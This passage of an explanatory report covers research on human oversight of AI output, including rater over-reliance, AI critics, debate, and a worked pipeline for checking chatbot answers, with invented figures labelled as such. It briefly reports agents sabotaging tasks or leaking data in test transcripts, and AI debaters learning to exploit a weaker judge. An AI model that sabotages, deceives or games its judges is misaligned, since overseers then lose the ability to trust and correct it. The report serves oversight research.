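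Shi and colleagues changed the method so that the AI first stated the overall goal and explained why each subtask mattered to that goal. People also reviewed the final answer. On transcripts of agents that might be sabotaging their task, people's accuracy rose from 61 percent unaided to 72 percent with subtasks. The collapse on deception therefore came from a fault in how the AI wrote the subtasks, which can be fixed. But Gemini alone also scored 72 percent, so people may mostly have adopted its answers.

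The subtasks often came with answers already filled in. On a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini had answered 96 percent of them, which left people mainly reviewing its work. Splitting a question into subtasks can also multiply errors. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after an unnamed Danish singer and 60 years after an unnamed Danish producer. Each of the three raters got subtasks that started from a different producer, and each arrived at a different wrong director. Gemini had found the right director when it answered the whole question by itself.

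### When people already know the AI's answer

People who oversee a powerful AI will often know what it has claimed before they start checking. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied whether people in this position can still find the AI's mistakes. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, which in this case is that the AI is probably right.

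In the first experiment, 192 online workers each answered four two-choice questions about medicine, contract law, the law of evidence, and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The researchers had chosen questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. The workers' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, below the 75 percent they would have scored by accepting all of the model's own answers.

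Half of the workers first read AI arguments for both answers. This made no clear difference to overall accuracy (73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others), but they did better on the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence, but it fits the fact-checking experiments in which two-sided explanations helped people reject wrong answers.

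The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer this time. In 40, people noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. People would find fewer contradictions if a model made the same mistake consistently.

The second experiment gave people far more time, as well as access to outside sources. In it, 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they saw an answer and argument from GPT-4, which was right 75 percent of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into.

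Participants were right on 73 percent of questions with the suggestions and 74 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggestions were likely to steer a non-expert in a useful direction, so better suggestions might have helped. Ten other people, who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73 percent. Two of them scored 88 and 90 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answer.

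After doing their own research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who earned an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more certain whenever they confirmed any part of GPT-4's argument. A wrong argument usually contains many true statements, so a search will confirm some of it.

Confirmation bias may not be the only cause, because the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also have misled people who searched the web with an open mind. Having a large group research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer could settle this, but ten people are too few.

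In the same paper, Recchia and colleagues cast doubt on a 2022 finding by Bowman and colleagues that people talking to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Their reanalysis of the data found that, on general-knowledge questions, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right. Successful participants may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the AI's answer on the rest. That strategy helps less as models become able to answer more of the questions people can answer themselves.

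### AI critics

An AI can also point out specific faults in a piece of work and leave the final judgment to a person. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT at OpenAI to do this for code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and record each one, so the researchers knew what a reviewer should find.

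CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than contractors reviewing code alone, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone, but not more complete than CriticGPT alone. They also reported fewer imaginary or trivial problems than CriticGPT alone. The contractors mainly helped by removing false alarms, which doesn't help with bugs CriticGPT missed.

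CriticGPT was also useful outside programming. It examined ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. For 24 percent of the answers in which it reported a problem, reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second rater worked without critiques, only 6 percent of the "flawless" answers got similarly poor ratings. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24 percent covers only answers CriticGPT flagged, and reading its critiques may have swayed some reviewers.

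A critique attached to a line of code has an advantage over a verdict because it shows the reviewer where to look. In this respect, it is more like the drawn route in the maze experiments than a written explanation. But the code in this test was short, and a fault spread across many files would be much harder to point to.

### Debates between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI that has more knowledge than its judges. Their theory was that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

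Whether debate helps a judge has depended on what the debaters know that the judge doesn't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier experiments. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer reading questions. In 2023, debate worked better than a single AI adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Later work with AI judges found that, when the debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

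People also bring their own beliefs to oversight tasks. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percent, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 percent.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on little-known scientific and technical topics, and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

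This is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The debate group started below 50 percent on a two-choice question, so some of its gain could have come from people reconsidering a bad first guess. Judging from the percentages, the groups probably had about 92 and 80 people, which is small enough that the 9-point gap between their final scores could also be due to chance.

The single adviser in these experiments is also a weak baseline. Researchers assign it to argue for the right answer only half the time, well below the break-even accuracy in the fact-checking experiments. A fairer baseline would be a strong model arguing for its own answer. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method had helped human judges more than this baseline.

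Much of the recent research replaces the human judge with a weaker AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate as a way to label answers for training. Carro and colleagues found mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the drop could be chance. They also cite an experiment in which debaters trained against an AI judge learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

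### What fact-checking has that other tasks may lack

A fact-checker can usually consult evidence that the AI did not produce, such as the council minutes that record Harwick's fare increase. Someone reading a transcript of an AI agent has mostly the agent's own words and actions, and may never learn what it was trying to do. An assistant could still quote two contradictory statements from the transcript, as in the conversation about eating disorders, without saying whether they amount to deception. This would be the closest equivalent to evidence-only assistance. It may help, but the fact-checking results don't show that it would.

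Fact-checking is also easy to split into parts that people can check separately. The mayor's sentence is accurate if its claims about ridership and fares are both accurate, so two people could check one each. In other oversight tasks, someone who checks the parts separately may also have to consider them together and in context, because a conversation can be deceptive even though every sentence in it is true, and a payment can be routine in one task and theft in another.

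Finally, fact-checking often has a reference label that most people would accept, while other tasks may have only a rough substitute. In the sabotage transcripts that Xu and colleagues used, an agent counted as deceptive only if it completed its secret task. An agent that tried and failed could therefore count as harmless, and a rater who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues found a transcript where this seems to have happened. The agent had leaked data, but raters who agreed with the AI that the agent was suspicious looked over-reliant on the AI.

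The chatbot replies were even harder to score. The reply that the original user had preferred counted as correct, but raters did not see the earlier conversation that might have explained the choice, so a rater who disagreed with that user was not necessarily wrong.

Researchers can get a firmer answer by planting errors, as contractors did for CriticGPT. But McAleese and colleagues warn that the bugs people insert are quite different from the ones models make, so a reviewer who is good at finding planted bugs may still miss real ones.

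## Designing a pipeline for checking AI output

Suppose a company wants to find the false statements in its chatbot's answers. It has an AI assistant that can check them and a limited number of hours from human raters. It could design its pipeline in this order:

1. Define the error that matters most.
2. Measure people and the AI separately at each step of checking.
3. Find the weakest step.
4. Choose the least leading help that addresses it.
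5. Pilot that help against an unaided group.
6. Set the routing rule on separate data.
7. Audit the answers that no person sees.

Experiments support the advice on choosing help, piloting it and setting the routing rule. The rest, including the order of the steps, is a proposal based on reasoning, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

### Finding the weakest step

The company first has to decide which errors it cares about. If 85 percent of the chatbot's answers are accurate, an assistant that labels every answer accurate will be right 85 percent of the time and catch no falsehoods. The company should therefore keep separate counts of false answers that pass and true answers that its raters reject. If passing a false answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a true one, catching 10 more false answers is worth rejecting up to 100 more true ones.

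The company then needs a few hundred answers with reliable labels. Jain and colleagues had three specially trained raters label each sentence and used the majority label. To test each step separately, the company can give people and the AI the correct result of the previous step. For example, both would get the same complete list of claims before searching for evidence, and the same decisive passages before drawing a conclusion. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

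| Step | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the claims | 95% | 92% |
| Finding the decisive evidence | 60% | 85% |
| Drawing the right conclusion | 90% | 80% |

If mistakes at different steps are unrelated, people get all three steps right on 51 percent of answers (0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90) and the AI does so on 63 percent. If the AI only finds the evidence and people do the rest, together they get all three right on 73 percent. So although the AI is more accurate than people overall, these raters need its conclusions less than any other part of its work.

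### Choosing and piloting the help

AI help is least leading when it reveals as little as possible about what the AI concluded. Raters who struggle to find evidence need relevant passages. Raters who overlook claims could see the AI's list of claims after reading the answer themselves, and raters who misread figures could see the calculation without the AI's verdict.

The help still has to be strong enough to improve raters' accuracy. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, search results alone did almost nothing for raters, while selected quotations made them more accurate. Simple software checks can also remove some bad output before anyone sees it. Jain and colleagues' software rejected any output that explained a claim without citing evidence or listed evidence it never used.

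In the pilot, the company should randomly assign raters to work with or without AI help, on the same answers and during the same weeks. Shi and colleagues recommend piloting the whole pipeline and checking, separately for each group, how many ratings each question received and whether the software read the answers correctly.

The pilot should include some answers that the company expects to leave to the AI. Jain and colleagues had raters check 611 sentences, although only 280 fell below their threshold for routing to people. They included the rest because AI assistance might have made raters accurate enough to justify sending them more sentences.

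### Setting the routing rule

The best threshold depends on how accurate people are with the chosen help, so the company should set it after the pilot. As before, q1 is people's accuracy where the AI is right and q0 their accuracy where it is wrong. If the AI has a probability a of being right, a person corrects an error with probability (1 − a)·q0 and overturns a right verdict with probability a·(1 − q1). Review therefore improves accuracy if

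a < q0 ÷ (q0 + 1 − q1)

The company should choose the threshold on one set of answers and test it on another. Shi and colleagues did this, and kept questions based on the same content in the same set. A company that checks single sentences should keep all the sentences from one chatbot answer together. Otherwise, the test set will contain near-copies of sentences used to choose the threshold, and the threshold will seem to work better than it does.

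The pipeline should also check the AI's confidence scores topic by topic, because scores that are too high on one topic can cancel out scores that are too low on another. Shi and colleagues rescaled their AI's scores, which brought them closer to its accuracy across all questions combined. Within single datasets, the average gap between scores and accuracy was still 14 to 18 percentage points.

Routing by raters' own confidence has a further risk, because AI assistance can raise that confidence. In the same experiments, raters who worked through AI-written subtasks reported more confidence, so the router chose their answers more often. The combined result was half a point less accurate than with unaided raters, though the difference could be due to chance.

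### An example with 10,000 answers a week

All the figures in this example are invented. The chatbot gives 10,000 answers a week that need checking, and the company can pay for 150 hours of human work. The assistant's verdict is right on 9,000 answers and wrong on 1,000.

The pipeline sends people the answers on which the assistant's confidence is 70 percent or less. Of these 1,200 answers, the assistant is right on 720 and wrong on 480. It is also wrong on 520 of the other 8,800, where its confidence is above 70 percent.

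Raters who see only evidence check 12 answers an hour, so the 1,200 answers take them 100 hours. Skilled checkers spend the other 50 hours auditing 300 randomly chosen confident answers, at 10 minutes each, without seeing the assistant's verdict. If they make no mistakes, they should find about 18 errors.

| | No help | Verdict and reasons | Evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | 70% | 85% | 80% |
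| q0 | 60% | 45% | 65% |
| AI errors people correct | 288 | 216 | 312 |
| AI errors people miss | 192 | 264 | 168 |
| Right verdicts people overturn | 216 | 108 | 144 |
| Confident errors the audit finds | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Confident errors nobody finds | 502 | 502 | 502 |
| Wrong final verdicts | 910 | 874 | 814 |

Raters who are shown only evidence end up with the fewest wrong verdicts, and they correct 96 more of the AI's errors than raters who are shown its verdict and reasons. Raters who see the verdict and reasons still reach more accurate final verdicts than unaided raters, although they correct 72 fewer of the AI's errors.

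Showing raters the AI's verdicts may save time. Suppose raters who see them check 16 answers an hour and finish in 75 hours. They could use the 25 hours saved to check the next 400 answers, on which the AI is right 300 times. They would fix 45 errors and overturn 45 correct verdicts, for no net gain. If the company spent those hours on 150 more audits instead, it would find about 9 more errors and still have 865 wrong verdicts.

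With these numbers, the verdict display is never the best choice for answers that people should review. It beats evidence alone only where the AI is right more than 80 percent of the time, and at that level both groups of raters would do more harm than good. With the accuracy rates that Jain and colleagues measured, evidence-only raters stop improving on the AI when it is right about 76 percent of the time, and the verdict display becomes better than evidence alone at about 74 percent, so the two limits almost coincide.

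In the evidence-only design, 502 of the 814 remaining errors are in confident answers that nobody has seen. Finding 18 errors in 300 audited answers suggests about 530 among the 8,800 answers, with a plausible range of roughly 340 to 820. Four weeks of similar audits would narrow the weekly estimate to between about 420 and 660.

The audit can also show where the confident errors are. Suppose several weeks of auditing show that the AI gets half of its 300 weekly answers about drug doses wrong. Sending all 300 to raters with evidence would take 25 hours and fix about 98 errors, but it would also overturn 30 correct verdicts. This would still be a much better use of the time than lowering everyone's workload or moving the threshold for all topics.

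### Asking for a judgment before showing advice

If the company wants to show verdicts anyway, it can make raters answer before seeing them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other cognitive forcing functions, which are design features meant to stop people from quickly accepting advice. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time.

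Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button, or wait 30 seconds before seeing the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, 49 percent of unaided answers identified the right ingredient, compared with 8 percent when people saw the suggestion immediately and 27 percent with the other three designs combined.

Forcing therefore removed less than half of the harm. It made no clear difference to overall accuracy (57 percent, compared with 56 percent), because people seem to have used good advice a little less. The published averages imply that q1 fell from about 72 to 67 percent. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the result is not specific to answering first. People rated the system as more complex when it used forcing.

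Later tests give mixed results. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see an AI's diagnosis before or after giving their own. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85 percent and those who answered first scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's diagnosis first scored about 9 points higher.

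That AI was very accurate, scoring about as well as or better than the doctors it assisted, so seeing its advice early was more likely to help. Everett and colleagues did not report separate results for the cases the AI got wrong, so when doctors see the advice could still affect how much they over-rely on it.

Researchers noticed that an AI's supposedly independent analysis of a medical case tended to echo the doctor's first answer, which the doctor had pasted in with the case. A company can prevent this by running the assistant before the rater starts and storing its output.

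*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

Answering first may not take much longer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found no increase in time in an experiment with radiologists, but those who answered first rated the AI's advice as less useful. In the experiment by Everett and colleagues, doctors took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding those who did not follow the instructions. An extra minute for each of the 1,200 answers in the example would add 20 hours a week. Raters may also become annoyed, since *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective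 forcing designs frustrating or cumbersome.

Having raters answer before they see the AI's advice is probably worth it when the AI's errors are serious and raters do reasonably well alone. It is less useful when the AI is far better than they are, because people tend to keep their first answer even when the advice is right. The first answers also let the company measure how often the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one.

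### Evidence first, more raters or a second model

A pipeline can also show the verdict only after the evidence. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read an AI summary and user reviews of a product. The summary influenced their opinions more when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order.

The fact-checking experiments tested factual judgments rather than product opinions, and they removed the AI's verdict instead of delaying it. Delaying the verdict is therefore a reasonable guess, and it would be easy to test. The company would need to record each rater's answer before showing the verdict, or it couldn't tell whether the verdict had persuaded the rater.

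If three raters with evidence checked each of the 1,200 answers and made mistakes independently, a majority vote would fix about 345 of the AI's errors and overturn 75 of its correct verdicts. This would leave about 102 fewer wrong verdicts than using one rater, but it would take 200 more hours, or nearly two hours for each error avoided.

Without those hours, three raters could check only the 400 answers on which the AI is least confident. If the AI is right on half of those, they would correct about 144 errors and overturn 21 right verdicts, a net gain of 123. Having one rater check each of the 1,200 answers gives a net gain of 168. The company should therefore use single raters at first and add more where a wrong verdict would do unusual harm. Majority votes improved accuracy in the experiments by Jain and colleagues, but people often share mistakes, so the real gain from voting is likely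 to be smaller than calculated here.

**Building the assistant on a different model from the chatbot helps only partly.** An assistant that uses the same model may accept the chatbot's mistakes because it would have made them too, but different models can also make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues measured how far errors coincided on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.60, while pairs of a model and a group of people scored 0.41.

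From Shi and colleagues' results, we can estimate that when one of the two models was wrong, the other was also wrong roughly three quarters of the time. This estimate is for models answering alone, and they did not test whether a different assistant helps people catch more errors.

A company that uses a checking assistant from a different supplier has to deal with two suppliers and may get a weaker assistant. Before doing so, it could run both models on its labelled answers and count how often they make the same mistake. It should also check whether the models draw on the same sources.

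### Planted errors

The company can't calculate q0 for ordinary answers, because it doesn't know which ones the AI misjudged. It can instead add to the queue some answers that it knows the AI misjudged, and calculate q0 for those.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much such a test can reveal. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

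| Radiologists | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Had the researchers used only right suggestions, the three groups would have looked almost equally good.

In the example, rating 25 planted errors a week would take about two hours. After four weeks, the company could estimate q0 with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. It must leave the planted answers out of its results and training data, and should tell raters that some answers will be tests, without saying which.

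Real errors from the audit are probably the best ones to plant, since invented errors can differ from those a model makes. Audited errors are also confident ones, so the company should mix in some less confident errors and report the two groups separately. Otherwise, a change in the mix could look like a change in the raters.

Planting errors might also keep people alert. The US health agency AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI rarely errs. In the example, raters already meet an AI error in two of every five answers, so a few more would hardly affect their attention. The effect could be larger for people who monitor an AI that is almost always right, but these sources don't test it. If planted errors do make people more alert, the q0 measured with them would be too high for a queue without them.

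### Signs of trouble in the data

A company can watch for most of these failures with records that its rating software already keeps.

| Failure | Sign in the data | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Raters follow the AI's errors | Agreement with the AI rises while q0 on planted errors falls | Remove the verdict or show it later |
| Raters stop reading carefully | Time per answer shrinks and q0 falls | Shorten shifts or reduce the workload |
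| Raters don't check the evidence | They seldom open sources | Show the relevant passage on the same screen |
| Raters guess when evidence is missing | "Can't tell" answers become rarer | Accept "can't tell" and stop scoring it as an error |
| The AI makes more confident errors | The audit finds more errors | Repair the search or send that topic to people |

The responses are reasoned proposals, and each needs its own before-and-after test.

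Higher agreement with the AI can reflect either over-reliance or better judgement. In the example, unaided raters agree with the AI on 58 percent of the answers they check, raters with evidence on 62 percent, and raters who see verdicts on 73 percent. But raters with evidence would also reach 71 percent if they became better at recognising right verdicts, with q1 rising from 80 to 95 percent and q0 staying the same. The company needs the planted errors to tell which has happened.

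Agreement among raters can mislead in the same way. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, AI help raised the agreement score among five clinicians from 0.49 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. The less experienced clinicians also became more accurate, so the greater agreement was not a bad sign here.

Practice can also shorten times, so shorter times matter mainly when q0 falls too. The company shouldn't respond by setting a minimum time, because Shi and colleagues found that large increases in time per question did not consistently improve accuracy.

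Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking, so raters who open few sources may be responding sensibly to a badly designed screen. The company should make sources quicker to check before it tells raters to try harder. Opening a source doesn't prove that someone read it, so the company could ask raters to mark the sentence that settled the question for a small random sample of answers.

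A drop in "can't tell" answers can be a warning sign, but it is easy to overlook because it looks like progress. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that, in one experiment with more than 800 people, advice lowered the share of such answers by 30 percentage points. Accuracy also fell, by 17 points without a reward for accuracy and by 11 points with one. A company that scores "can't tell" answers as wrong, as Jain and colleagues did, would miss the drop.

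### What the EU AI Act says about over-reliance

The EU AI Act will also require providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on AI output automatically or too much, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Under the July 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex, this duty will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. Many fact-checking tools may fall outside both groups.

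Warning raters that the AI can be wrong may reduce over-reliance, but it doesn't prevent it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced the influence of biased AI advice. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts over-relied on them despite warnings. Every assisted group received the warnings, so the experiment can't show whether over-reliance would have been worse without them. A company that adds a warning can test its effect by showing it to a random half of its raters and comparing how many planted errors each half catches.
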